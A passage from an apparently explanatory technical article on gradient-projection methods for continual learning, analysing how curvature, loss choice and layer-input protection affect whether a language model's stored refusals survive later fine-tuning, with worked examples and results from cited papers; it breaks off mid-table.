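where f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs and each r is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, r is the model's probability for a token minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the weight on that token's output gradient is −0.01. At 0.9999 it is −0.0001. The loss gradient therefore comes mostly from the refusals that the model has learned least well, and contains almost nothing about the rest.

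The direction of the loss gradient p is also unstable. A step δ changes p by about Hδ, which can be larger than p near a minimum, so a direction measured just before the step may be badly wrong by the end of it. Farajtabar and colleagues give the vanishing gradient as a reason for their design, noting that the loss gradient on well-fitted examples can carry little information about the old task.

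### Why orthogonality to the outputs cancels the curvature term

Differentiating the chain-rule formula once more gives the Hessian of the loss on one example:

∇²ℓ = Σₖ Σₘ aₖₘ ∇fₖ ∇fₘᵀ + Σₖ rₖ ∇²fₖ

Here aₖₘ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to outputs k and m. The double sum, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, multiplied by the rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. The remaining sum contains the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, weighted by the same factors r. If the model fits the example perfectly, every r is zero and only the Gauss–Newton matrix remains.

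For a step δ, the second-order change in the loss is then

½δᵀ(∇²ℓ)δ = ½ Σₖ Σₘ aₖₘ (∇fₖ·δ)(∇fₘ·δ)

Every term contains the dot product of δ with an output gradient, so the whole expression is zero if δ is orthogonal to all these gradients. The average over the stored examples is also zero if δ is orthogonal to every output gradient on each example. The first-order change is zero as well, since the loss gradient is a sum of output gradients. A step that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order therefore leaves the loss unchanged to second order. Lanzillotta and colleagues use this argument in their 2023 paper to prove that OGD's constraint removes the second-order damage when training on the old task has ended at a minimum.

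A step of length s orthogonal to the output gradients still moves each output by an amount of order s², because the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. Near a minimum of the loss, the loss depends on the square of the outputs' movement, so it rises only by an amount of order s⁴. In the previous section's parabola example, the first step with the output direction removed changed f by s²/2 and the protected loss by s⁴/8.

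The argument requires the factors r to be negligible, which depends on the loss. With squared error, r is the remaining error, so it shrinks as the fit improves while the second derivative stays at one. With cross-entropy, both shrink together as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.99, r for the correct logit is −0.01, and the second derivative with respect to that logit is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The part of the Hessian that output projection misses therefore need not be small compared with the part it removes, even though both are small in absolute terms. The argument is simpler if the protected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, because every r is then exactly zero at the start, whatever the probabilities.

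Methods that penalize parameter changes instead of projecting them away have a similar problem. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to parameters that matter to old tasks, often estimating their importance from squared loss gradients. Examples with small remaining errors then contribute very little to the estimate. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) uses an importance matrix that divides out the size of the error. For a model with one output and a squared-error loss, this matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix.

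### Choosing which outputs to protect

Protecting every output of a language model is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a hundred stored refusals of 50 tokens each produce 160 million logits, and each logit's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. If the developers keep only the gradient of the correct token's logit at each position, as OGD does for classifiers, 5,000 gradients remain.

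Farajtabar and colleagues found that protecting only the correct logit worked slightly better than protecting all the logits or their average. Lanzillotta and colleagues offer an explanation based on the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Near the end of training, if the wrong classes share the remaining probability evenly, the second derivative for the correct logit is larger than the others by a factor of roughly the number of classes. By this reasoning, the shortcut should work with many classes but fail with two classes or with squared error.

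Even with many classes, the small entries can add up, because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct class has a logit of 5 while the others have logits of 0. The correct class then has a probability of 94%. If a step leaves its logit at 5 but raises all the others to 3, its probability falls to 45%. A projection that protects only the correct logit would allow this step.

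Another way to save storage is to compress the directions. *One-Pass Learning via Bridging Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Recursive Least-Squares* (Min, Ahn and Azizan, 2022) does this with incremental principal component analysis, which keeps a fixed number of the most important directions and updates them as new examples arrive. Storage no longer grows with the number of examples, but the projection no longer prevents updates along the discarded directions.

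Developers can also protect the loss on each stored example separately, by removing one direction per example from the update. This still projects against loss gradients, but it keeps information that averaging them would lose. If the loss on one refusal has the gradient (1, 0) and the loss on another has (−1, 0), the average is zero, although a step along the first axis would damage one refusal and strengthen the other. Removing both gradients from the update blocks that step.

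In *Past, Future, All at Once*, Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared removing the average gradient with removing individual gradients. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7b on mathematics, then projected the accumulated parameter change, layer by layer, using 256 stored factual questions. To measure old knowledge, they took the score on each of three factual question sets as a percentage of the original model's score and averaged the percentages. The result was 71.3% without projection. Removing only the average gradient didn't help (70.8%), but removing the individual gradients raised the result to 111.6%, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems stayed at 51.86%.

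The average is above 100% only because the model's score on one question set, WebQS, rose from 5.81 to 9.01. Its scores on the other two stayed below the original model's, so it did not keep everything. The comparison also comes from a single training run, but the two kinds of projection used the same stored questions and differed by about 41 points. Individual loss gradients may work less well for a behavior that the model has learned almost perfectly, because they also shrink as the model fits each example more closely.

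### A worked example: moving around a circle

The parabola example had one protected output, whose gradient points along the same line as the loss gradient whenever the error is not zero. With two outputs, the two kinds of projection behave differently. Suppose the outputs u and v both have a target of zero, and let the protected loss be ½(u² + v²). Both u and v are parameters of the model, and the other parameters affect only the training loss. The run starts at u = v = 0, where both outputs match their targets.

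Suppose the projection removes the gradient of the protected loss, which is (u, v). This gradient is zero at the start, so the projection leaves the first step unchanged. That step has length s = 0.01 and raises the protected loss by ½s² = 0.00005. From then on, the gradient points directly away from the origin, so the projection removes the part of the training pull along that line and leaves the part tangent to the circle through the current point. As on the round bowl earlier, a straight step of length s tangent to the circle ends slightly outside it, which raises the loss by another 0.00005.

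In the worst case, the pull keeps turning so that every step has length s and is tangent to the circle. After 10,000 steps the protected loss is 0.5, even though the program recomputed the gradient before every step and each step was exactly orthogonal to it. A-GEM gives the same result, because a pull tangent to the circle has a dot product of zero with the loss gradient. A-GEM does not count this as a conflict, so it applies the step unchanged.

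The output gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) everywhere, so removing them from each update keeps u and v fixed. The protected loss therefore stays at zero after any number of steps, and the model can learn only through its other parameters. The protection is exact because u and v are linear in the parameters. When the outputs are curved, as on the parabola, some drift remains.

The damage under loss projection depends heavily on how the pull changes. If the pull always points along u, the first step goes to (0.01, 0), where the pull is parallel to the gradient. Projection therefore reduces every later step to zero, and the loss stays at 0.00005.

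Suppose instead that the pull has length 0.01 and a new random direction at each step. If the program projects every time, it keeps only the part of each pull along the circle, and the expected rise is half the worst case, or 0.25 after 10,000 steps. If it projects only on conflict, as A-GEM does, it also keeps the pulls that point inward. These bring u and v back toward zero, so the protected loss stays around 0.0001 however long the run lasts. A-GEM lets a little damage through, but this makes the loss gradient nonzero, and the method can then correct steps that would add to the damage. This may explain part of A-GEM's usefulness in practice, despite the vanishing gradient. Real training pulls are neither fully random nor as unfavorable as the worst case, so the example gives only a range of outcomes.

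### Forbidding increases does not undo earlier damage

The inward pulls in the random case happened by chance. The conflict rules in GEM and A-GEM do not actively bring the protected loss back down. Suppose the loss on the stored refusals was 0.10 when the tutor's mathematics training began, and curvature has since raised it to 0.15. GEM's original goal was to keep the loss at or below 0.10, but the condition it enforces compares each step only with the current parameters, so it now permits any step that keeps the loss at 0.15. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose this condition partly because it avoids storing the old model.

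Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) identify a related limitation in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*. They write both methods' updates as weighted sums of the new and old gradients. The new gradient always has a weight of one, and the weights on the old gradients depend only on the gradients, so a doubling of a protected loss does not by itself increase the weight on its gradient.

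GEM does have a setting that pushes the old losses down. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add a small constant to each multiplier v, so every update includes some of each old gradient, as in rehearsal, even when the gradients don't conflict. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) calls this constant the memory strength and reports that it raised average accuracy by 1.85 points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated ones.

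Output projection is even less able to reverse earlier forgetting. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that an update can do this only by retracing the harmful part of the earlier parameter movement. Restoring an output to first order requires a step with some component along the output's gradient, and OGD removes that component whether it would help or harm.

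## When is preservation exact over any distance?

Preservation is exact over any distance if the directions that affect the protected outputs stay the same however far the parameters move. This holds for models that are linear in their parameters, and approximately for very wide networks. In an ordinary deep network, the output gradients change during training, but developers can still keep the outputs on stored examples exactly constant by making each layer's weight updates orthogonal to the inputs that layer receives on those examples. This removes many more directions from each update, which limits what the network can learn.

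### Models that are linear in their parameters

Suppose a model's output is w·x, the dot product of its parameters w and its input x. The output gradient is then x itself, whatever the parameters are. If training moves the parameters by a total displacement D that is orthogonal to x, the new output is

(w + D)·x = w·x + D·x = w·x

When the output is linear in the parameters, there is no curvature term, so updates orthogonal to its gradient leave it unchanged after any number of steps. The gradient is also constant, so computing it once works as well as recomputing it at every step.

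For example, let w = (1, 1) and let the old input be (1, 2), which gives an output of 3. OGD then allows only steps along (2, −1). If the new task is to output 5 for the input (1, 0), training moves the parameters to (5, −1). The new output is 5, and the old one is still 5 − 2 = 3. Even if the learning rate were so large that training diverged, the old output would stay at 3.

A model can be linear in its parameters but nonlinear in its input. For example, when developers train only the last layer of a network, the output gradient is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, and these features don't change during training.

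Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, analyze linear regression on a series of tasks. Once the model has solved the old tasks, OGD amounts to gradient descent within the set of parameters that solve them all. With a suitable learning rate, it converges to the parameters in this set that perform best on the new task. Therefore, if some setting of the parameters solves every task, OGD can learn them all without forgetting any.

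If no solution fits both tasks, exact protection can make the new task impossible to learn. Suppose the new task in the example were to output 10 for the input (2, 4). This input is twice the old one, so protecting the old output fixes the new one at 6. Peng and colleagues describe the general case, in which the solutions to the two tasks form parallel planes. OGD then stays on the first plane however long it trains.

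### Very wide networks

Deep networks are not linear in their parameters, but they come closer to it as their layers get wider. In a very wide network so many parameters contribute to each output that each one needs to change only slightly to fit new data. The output gradients then stay almost constant, which is the lazy regime. For parameters w that start at w₀, the output on an input x is approximately

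f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

This is a linear model in w, with the initial output gradient in place of x. Theorists usually describe the regime with the tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the output gradients of every pair of inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* proves that OGD causes no forgetting in this regime. If the output gradient of an old training example is stored, the model's output on that example after any number of later tasks equals its output at the end of the example's own task. With unlimited storage, the training error on every old task therefore stays constant. The proof assumes that the linear approximation is exact, that the loss is squared error with a penalty on moving away from the previous task's solution, and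 that the learning rate is small enough for training to converge.

For unseen examples, the paper proves only an upper bound on the error. The bound for ordinary gradient descent includes a term for forgetting that the bound for OGD lacks. Both bounds grow when successive tasks are dissimilar.

A real network has finite width, so its output gradients change, and the approximation gets worse with distance. In the parabola example, if the protected output is f = y − cx²/2, where c sets the curvature, a run with a frozen direction ends with f = −cx²/2. With c = 1, the output drifts by 0.5 at x = 1, as before. With c = 0.001, it drifts by only 0.0005 at x = 1, but by 5 at x = 100. Low curvature makes the protection nearly exact only over a limited distance. Wide networks benefit because their curvature is low relative to the distance that training has to cover.

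To test this, the paper varied the width of the hidden layers in networks that classify digits and CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy on the stored examples fell less in wider networks, as the theorem predicts. The paper then compared OGD with OGD+, which recomputes its stored gradients after each task. If the output gradients stay constant, recomputing them should make no difference. The table gives the average forgetting in percentage points. The second column is the number of trainable parameters divided by the average number of training examples per task.

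| Test | Parameters per example | OGD | OGD+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted digits, 15 tasks | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits, 15 tasks | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 (bird photographs), 10 tasks | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On the digits, changing gradients account for between a third and a half of the forgetting. On the other two tests the gradients change less, yet OGD still forgets 13 to 21 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only stored examples, while the forgetting scores cover each task as a whole. In these experiments OGD also stored only the gradient of the correct class's output, so the other logits could still change. Even in the lazy regime, then, OGD can fail to preserve a behavior if the stored gradients cover too little of it.

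### Protecting the inputs to each layer

A deep network can keep its outputs on stored examples exactly constant without being wide. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication is linear in W, so the argument for linear models applies to one layer at a time. If a change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0, then (W + ΔW)x = Wx, however large ΔW is.

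Now suppose that training changes all the layers at once, and that the change to each layer sends every stored input to that layer to zero. The outputs on the stored examples stay constant, by induction over the layers:

1. The input to the first layer is the raw example, which doesn't depend on any weights. The change to the first layer sends it to zero, so the layer's output is the same as before.
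2. The second layer therefore receives the same input as when the developers stored it. The change to the second layer sends this input to zero as well, so its output is also the same.
3. The same reasoning carries over from each layer to the next, up to the network's final output.

The argument uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds for steps of any size. It also holds for any number of steps, because a sum of matrices that each send x to zero also sends x to zero. The stored inputs never go out of date, because the protection keeps the old inputs to every layer the same. The frozen directions in the earlier sections failed because the gradient changed as the parameters moved.

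A single row of weights, (3, 1), gives an output of 5 on the stored input (1, 2). Adding 1,000 times (2, −1) changes the row to (2003, −999), and its output is still 2003 − 1998 = 5.

OGD gives a weaker guarantee because it lets changes in different layers compensate for each other. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and its output on the input 1 is ab. At a = b = 1, the output gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows a step of (0.1, −0.1). The two weight changes cancel to first order, but the output falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The difference of −0.01 is the product of the two weight changes. Protecting the layer inputs prevents this error by keeping each layer's output fixed separately, which in this network means that neither weight can move.

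### How the methods choose their directions

Two methods from 2021 apply this idea. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the form of the loss gradient for a layer's weights. On one example it is the matrix δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal that comes back from the next layer. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so gradient descent changes the weights only along the inputs that the layer receives. To protect the old inputs, the method removes the part of the new gradient that lies along them:

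1. After each task, run a sample of its training examples through the network (between 100 and 300 in the experiments) and record the inputs to every layer.
2. For each layer, use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the recorded inputs they account for. Keep just enough of them to account for a set share of the inputs' total squared length, such as 97%. Store them as the columns of a matrix M.
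3. During later tasks, replace each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ before taking the step.
4. After each new task, add only the directions that M doesn't already contain.

In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across an image, the patches under the filter take the place of the inputs. Each stored vector is as long as a layer's input, while OGD's are as long as the full list of parameters. On permuted digits, Saha and colleagues' method needed about 400 times less memory than OGD.

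Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, enforce the same condition by computing the directions in which updates are allowed. For each layer, their method, Adam-NSCL, stores the average of xxᵀ over all old inputs x to that layer, a square matrix whose size doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The null space of this matrix consists of the directions orthogonal to every old input. Wang and colleagues prove that the old outputs stay constant if every step at every layer lies in that layer's null space. The method projects the update onto this space after the Adam optimizer has rescaled each parameter's step, rather than projecting the gradient beforehand.

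### When the protection stops being exact

The induction covers only weights that multiply a stored input. Many layers also add biases, and changing a bias shifts the layer's output on every example. Saha and colleagues use networks without biases. Developers could also freeze the biases, or treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1 and protect that input too.

Normalization layers cause a similar problem. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using learned parameters and running averages of the data. If either changes, so do the inputs to all later layers. Saha and colleagues train the normalization parameters on the first task and keep them fixed afterwards. In most of their experiments, each task also has its own final layer, which training on other tasks doesn't change, so only the shared layers need protection.

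Preservation is inexact mainly because the subspace is truncated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real layer's covariance matrix may have no zero singular values, and therefore no exact null space. They therefore treat a direction as free if its singular value is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they used a multiple of 50, and the singular values of the directions counted as free made up less than 5% of the total in every layer.

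Similarly, gradient projection memory with a threshold of 97% leaves up to 3% of the inputs' squared length unprotected. An input with 3% of its squared length outside the protected directions has a component there about 17% as long as the input itself. The error is first-order, so smaller steps do not reduce it. In the example above, suppose another old input is (1.1, 2), and only the direction of (1, 2) is stored. The original row gives it an output of 5.3. After the row has moved to (2003, −999), the output is 205.3. The error grows in proportion to the distance moved along the free direction. Once it changes one layer's output, the next layer no longer receives the input that its projection protects.

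Saha and colleagues use the term "interference activation" for ΔWx, the change in a layer's output on an old input. They measured it on CIFAR-100. As they raised the threshold, its values clustered more tightly around zero, forgetting fell, and accuracy rose.

Adam-NSCL, which uses an approximate null space, forgets. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that its backward transfer was −2.98 and −3.66 points on CIFAR-100 split into 10 and 20 tasks, and −7.19 on Tiny ImageNet split into 25. Elastic weight consolidation, which only penalizes parameter changes, had similar backward transfer (−2.83, −3.72 and −6.71), but its accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower.

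Protecting more directions does not always help much. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight kinds of text, one after another. Raising the number of protected directions in Adam-NSCL from 96 to 768 reduced the forgetting score only from 11.4 to 10.4, with almost no gain near 768. A second projection method scored about 1.8 lower at every number of directions. Either 768 directions still do not cover most of what matters for the earlier text, or much of the forgetting has another cause.

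The protection is also guaranteed to be exact only for stored inputs. An unseen example that is a linear combination of stored inputs gets the same protection in the first layer. But the nonlinear function can then turn it into something that is not a linear combination of the second layer's stored inputs, so the protection may not be exact from the second layer on.

### A curvature theory that covers both methods

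Lanzillotta and colleagues (2023) compare OGD and gradient projection memory within a single theory based on curvature. The theory assumes that training on each task ends very close to a minimum of that task's loss, and that the solutions to all the tasks lie close together in parameter space. The first assumption implies that, at each old task's solution, the gradient of its loss is almost zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The second implies that the terms beyond second order in the loss's Taylor expansion are small.

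Let Δ be the total displacement during training on task t, and let H₁, H₂ and so on be the Hessians of the old losses, each measured at the end of its own task. If the model has forgotten nothing so far, it forgets nothing on task t exactly when

Δᵀ(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₜ₋₁)Δ = 0

Lanzillotta and colleagues call this the null-forgetting constraint. None of the terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. The parameters therefore move only along directions in which every old loss is flat. The constraint also removes the cross terms between tasks, because ΔᵀHΔ = 0 implies HΔ = 0 when H has no negative eigenvalues.

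OGD satisfies the constraint under the first assumption alone. The proof is the Gauss–Newton argument from the previous section, which requires the Gauss–Newton matrix to approximate the full Hessian well. On a small digit classifier, the similarity between the two matrices was about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Showing that OGD causes no forgetting also requires the second assumption, because the constraint does not control what happens far from the old solutions.

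Lanzillotta and colleagues prove, without either assumption, that each step of gradient projection memory in a ReLU network is orthogonal to the old loss gradient at the current parameters, and that the curvature within each layer adds nothing to the old loss. Both results hold at every point along the training path. If there is also no curvature between layers, meaning the Hessian is zero outside the blocks belonging to single layers, the method causes no forgetting anywhere in parameter space.

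They checked this last condition on the digit classifier and found that it does not hold. But the condition is unnecessary when the projection is exact. Their proof shows that the method freezes the inputs to every layer on the stored examples, and by the induction above, this fixes the network's outputs. The old loss on these examples is then constant regardless of its Hessian, and the argument works for any nonlinear activation function, not just ReLU.

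### Testing the theory on rotated digits

The two methods should therefore behave alike when the parameters stay close to the old solutions and differently when the parameters move far away. This matches the rotated-digit experiment described earlier, where both methods forgot little at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only gradient projection memory forgot little at 0.01.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how much each method violated the null-forgetting constraint. At the low learning rate, the average violation was 0.0001 for OGD, 0.004 for gradient projection memory and 0.27 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Both methods also violated the constraint less than SGD at the high rate. OGD's failure at that rate suggests that the constraint no longer predicted forgetting, because it relies on Hessians measured too far from the current weights.

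The Taylor expansion also became less accurate at that distance, as the earlier figures for plain SGD showed. The table splits the Taylor prediction into its gradient and curvature terms and adds results for the most recent old task alone. The last three columns give the average error of each prediction.

| Old tasks | Learning rate | Distance moved | Rise in old loss | Gradient term only | Curvature term only | Both terms |
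| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.00001 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.01 | 8.19 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Most recent | 0.00001 | 0.71 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Most recent | 0.01 | 5.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The gradient term alone did no better than predicting no change, as expected near a minimum. The curvature term did well at the high rate for the most recent task, with an error of 0.09 on a rise of 0.33, but poorly over all the old tasks.

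Lanzillotta and colleagues used a different test for larger networks, where the full Hessian is impractical to compute. They moved a trained network a set distance, either along the top eigenvectors of its Hessian or in random directions, and compared the changes in the loss. Close to the solution, moving along the eigenvectors raised the loss much more. Beyond a certain distance, both raised it about equally. Directions measured at the old solution are therefore worth protecting only within a limited region, which was larger for larger networks.

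### What exactness costs

Protecting layer inputs removes far more directions than OGD does, because the condition ΔWx = 0 imposes one equation per row of W. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and 10 outputs, OGD removes one direction from parameter space per stored example, or ten if it protects every logit. Protecting the layer inputs removes 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 per example.

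These directions run out as tasks accumulate, because a layer with n inputs has only n perpendicular directions to protect. Saha and colleagues list how many directions their method added on each of ten permuted-digit tasks, using the same network. They protected 95% of the squared length in the first layer and 99% in the others. The table shows how many directions remained free.

| Tasks learned | First layer (of 784) | Second layer (of 100) | Third layer (of 100) |
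| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 703 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 562 | 7 | 29 |
| 6 | 394 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 241 | 0 | 12 |

After six tasks the second layer could no longer change, so the network had to learn the remaining four through its first and last layers. It still reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on all ten tasks at once. Later tasks also used up fewer new directions than earlier ones, because their inputs overlapped more with those already stored.

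Less similar tasks fill the space faster. After five different image datasets, including digits, clothing and house numbers, 78% of the available directions were protected. Saha and colleagues note that a network can learn nothing new once all its directions are protected, so a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that implements both methods, describes the same limit for Adam-NSCL.

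Projection can impair new learning long before the protected directions fill the parameter space. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a ResNet on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 and projected out the top eigenvectors of each old task's Hessian. With 20 eigenvectors per task, average forgetting fell from 29 to 16 points. But average accuracy on each task just after training on it fell from 50.7% without projection to 41.9% with 20 eigenvectors and 37.0% with 40. With 40 per task, only 760 directions were protected by the last task, in a network with about 500,000 parameters. Evidently, the directions that mattered most to the old tasks were also useful for learning new ones. Accuracy over all the tasks at the end of training was still higher with projection than without it.

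The argument extends to the attention layers of a language model, since these compute their values from linear layers, but it requires protecting the input at every token position. The mathematics tutor's hundred stored refusals, at 50 tokens each, have 5,000 positions, not counting their prompts. If a layer's input has 2,048 entries, 5,000 different inputs will usually span the whole space, so exact protection would prevent the layer from changing at all. To teach the model any mathematics through that layer, the developers would have to store fewer refusals or truncate the subspace, and either way, preservation would no longer be exact for all hundred.

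## Does curvature turn training toward the sensitive directions?

Curvature in the training loss changes the gradient's direction as the parameters move, so training that starts orthogonal to the sensitive directions can turn toward them. Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning to this turning, but they did not measure it. In image classifiers, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, 2025) found that a large share of the first update already lies in the old task's sensitive directions, before any turning. A projection applied at every step removes both effects, as long as it covers the sensitive directions and those directions do not change after developers measure them.

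### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues assume that the model performs the protected behavior perfectly before fine-tuning. Their protected loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so a small displacement Δ raises it by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix at the start. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses the same formula to define a safe region of displacements whose predicted damage stays below a chosen limit. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow along the sensitive directions and long along the others.

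Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, which seems unlikely if updates point in random directions. In a model with n parameters, a random direction has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in any fixed subspace of d dimensions. With a billion parameters and 100 sensitive directions, that is one ten-millionth. Springer and colleagues therefore conclude that real updates are not random in this way.

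Their explanation requires three properties, together called the Alignment Instability Condition, to hold at the starting parameters. Let g and C be the gradient and Hessian of the training loss, and let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions.

1. The behavior depends strongly on only a few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
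2. Training starts almost orthogonal to these directions, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. The curvature of the training loss turns the gradient toward these directions. The length of F^½PCg is at least γ, a positive number.

In the third property, Cg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along g. Multiplying by P keeps the part of this change that lies in the sensitive directions, and F^½ weights each direction by how strongly it affects the outputs.

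### From an orthogonal start to quartic growth

Springer and colleagues analyze gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where the time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The parameters move with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Cg, so their acceleration is Cg, and to second order the displacement is

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −tg + ½t²Cg

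The first term is almost orthogonal to the sensitive directions. The second is not, and it grows with the square of the time. Applying F^½P to both sides shows that the weighted displacement in the sensitive directions has a length of at least

½γt² − √λ₁ εt − terms of order t³

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. The protected loss is about half the square of this length. Once the t² term dominates, the loss is therefore about γ²t⁴/8 or more, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. (The published law is λγ²t⁴, but γ already contains the eigenvalues of F, and the proof gives γ²t⁴.)

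The lower bound on the drift becomes positive only after a waiting time of 2√λ₁ ε/γ. The main theorem gives this time as 2ε/γ, but the proof includes the factor √λ₁. With γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ₁ = 100, the waiting time is 0.2 rather than 0.02. The small initial overlap can cause some damage before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any. It also guarantees none at long times, when the t³ terms dominate, so if ε is large compared with γ, there may be no period in which the theorem applies.

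If the gradient overlaps the sensitive directions from the start by a fixed amount c, the loss grows as ½λc²t² instead. Springer and colleagues use the quartic law to explain why refusals can collapse suddenly, and cite experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five gradient steps. But a quartic curve is flatter at the start than a quadratic one, so a collapse in the first few steps fits an initial overlap at least as well.

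Curvature turns training toward the sensitive direction in a simple model with two parameters, x and y. Let the protected output be y, with a target of zero and a protected loss of ½y², and let the training loss be −x − xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the training gradient is (−1, 0), which is exactly orthogonal to the sensitive direction y. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the training loss. After a short time t, gradient flow gives x ≈ t and y ≈ t²/2, so the protected loss is about t⁴/8, which is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

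### Why a fixed projection stops the turning

In this example the developers could subtract the y component from every update. Then y would stay at zero however long training lasted and however much the training loss curved. The same is true of any fixed subspace. Subtracting its component from every update keeps the total displacement orthogonal to it, so PΔ is always zero.

The theorem therefore applies to ordinary fine-tuning that starts orthogonal, not to training with a projection at every step. Springer and colleagues warn that curvature will inevitably bend training back into sensitive regions unless developers keep updating the projection. A fixed projection can fail, but not because of the third property of their condition. That property concerns the original sensitive directions, which the projection blocks.

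Two sources of damage remain. The less sensitive directions still have some curvature, although to second order this adds at most ½ε|Δ|² under the first property. The sensitive directions can also change during training, which affects the higher-order terms. In the earlier parabola example, the protected output y − x²/2 is sensitive only to y at the start but becomes increasingly sensitive to x.

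The table combines the two examples. All runs start at (0, 0), and the losses are approximations for small t. "Fixed projection" means removing the y component from every update.

| Protected output | Training loss | Updates | Protected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | −x − xy | Unprotected | t⁴/8 |
| y | −x − xy | Fixed projection | 0 |
| y − x²/2 | −x | Fixed projection | t⁴/8 |
| y − x²/2 | −x − xy | Unprotected | t⁸/128 |
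| y − x²/2 | −x − xy | Fixed projection | t⁴/8 |

In the third row, the loss grows as t⁴ even though the training gradient never changes direction. So quartic growth in a real model would not prove that the training loss had turned training toward the sensitive directions.

The fourth row is a counterexample to the quartic law as stated. It satisfies all three properties, with ε = 0 and γ = 1, yet the loss grows only as t⁸. The training gradient turns toward y at the rate needed for the parameters to follow the parabola, so the two effects cancel. Adding a fixed projection increases the loss here because it stops the parameters from following the curve.

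The proof does not cover this case because it subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴, and for small t the error is larger. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate, but their result then requires the turning from curvature to outweigh the rotation, and in the fourth row it does not. They treat rotation only as something that could reduce the guaranteed drift, and do not prove that it harms a run with a fixed projection.

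In February 2026, Springer and colleagues called degradation under their condition structurally inevitable. In June, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include Springer, stated more cautiously that curvature "can induce" drift and that static first-order protection "can fail". (The abstract listed for this paper describes the alignment theory, not the attack method in the title.) The paper still presents the three properties as sufficient to guarantee degradation, which the fourth row contradicts unless the sensitive directions rotate slowly enough.

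### Evidence from language models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on language models. To check the first property, they took 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and computed the gradient of each response's log-probability for one weight matrix at a time. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection and built a Fisher matrix from the results. In every type of layer, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which supports the property. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of the concentration comes from the sample size.

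They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For each run they calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the weights. The score is twice the second-order prediction of the protected loss. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

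| Fine-tuning data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
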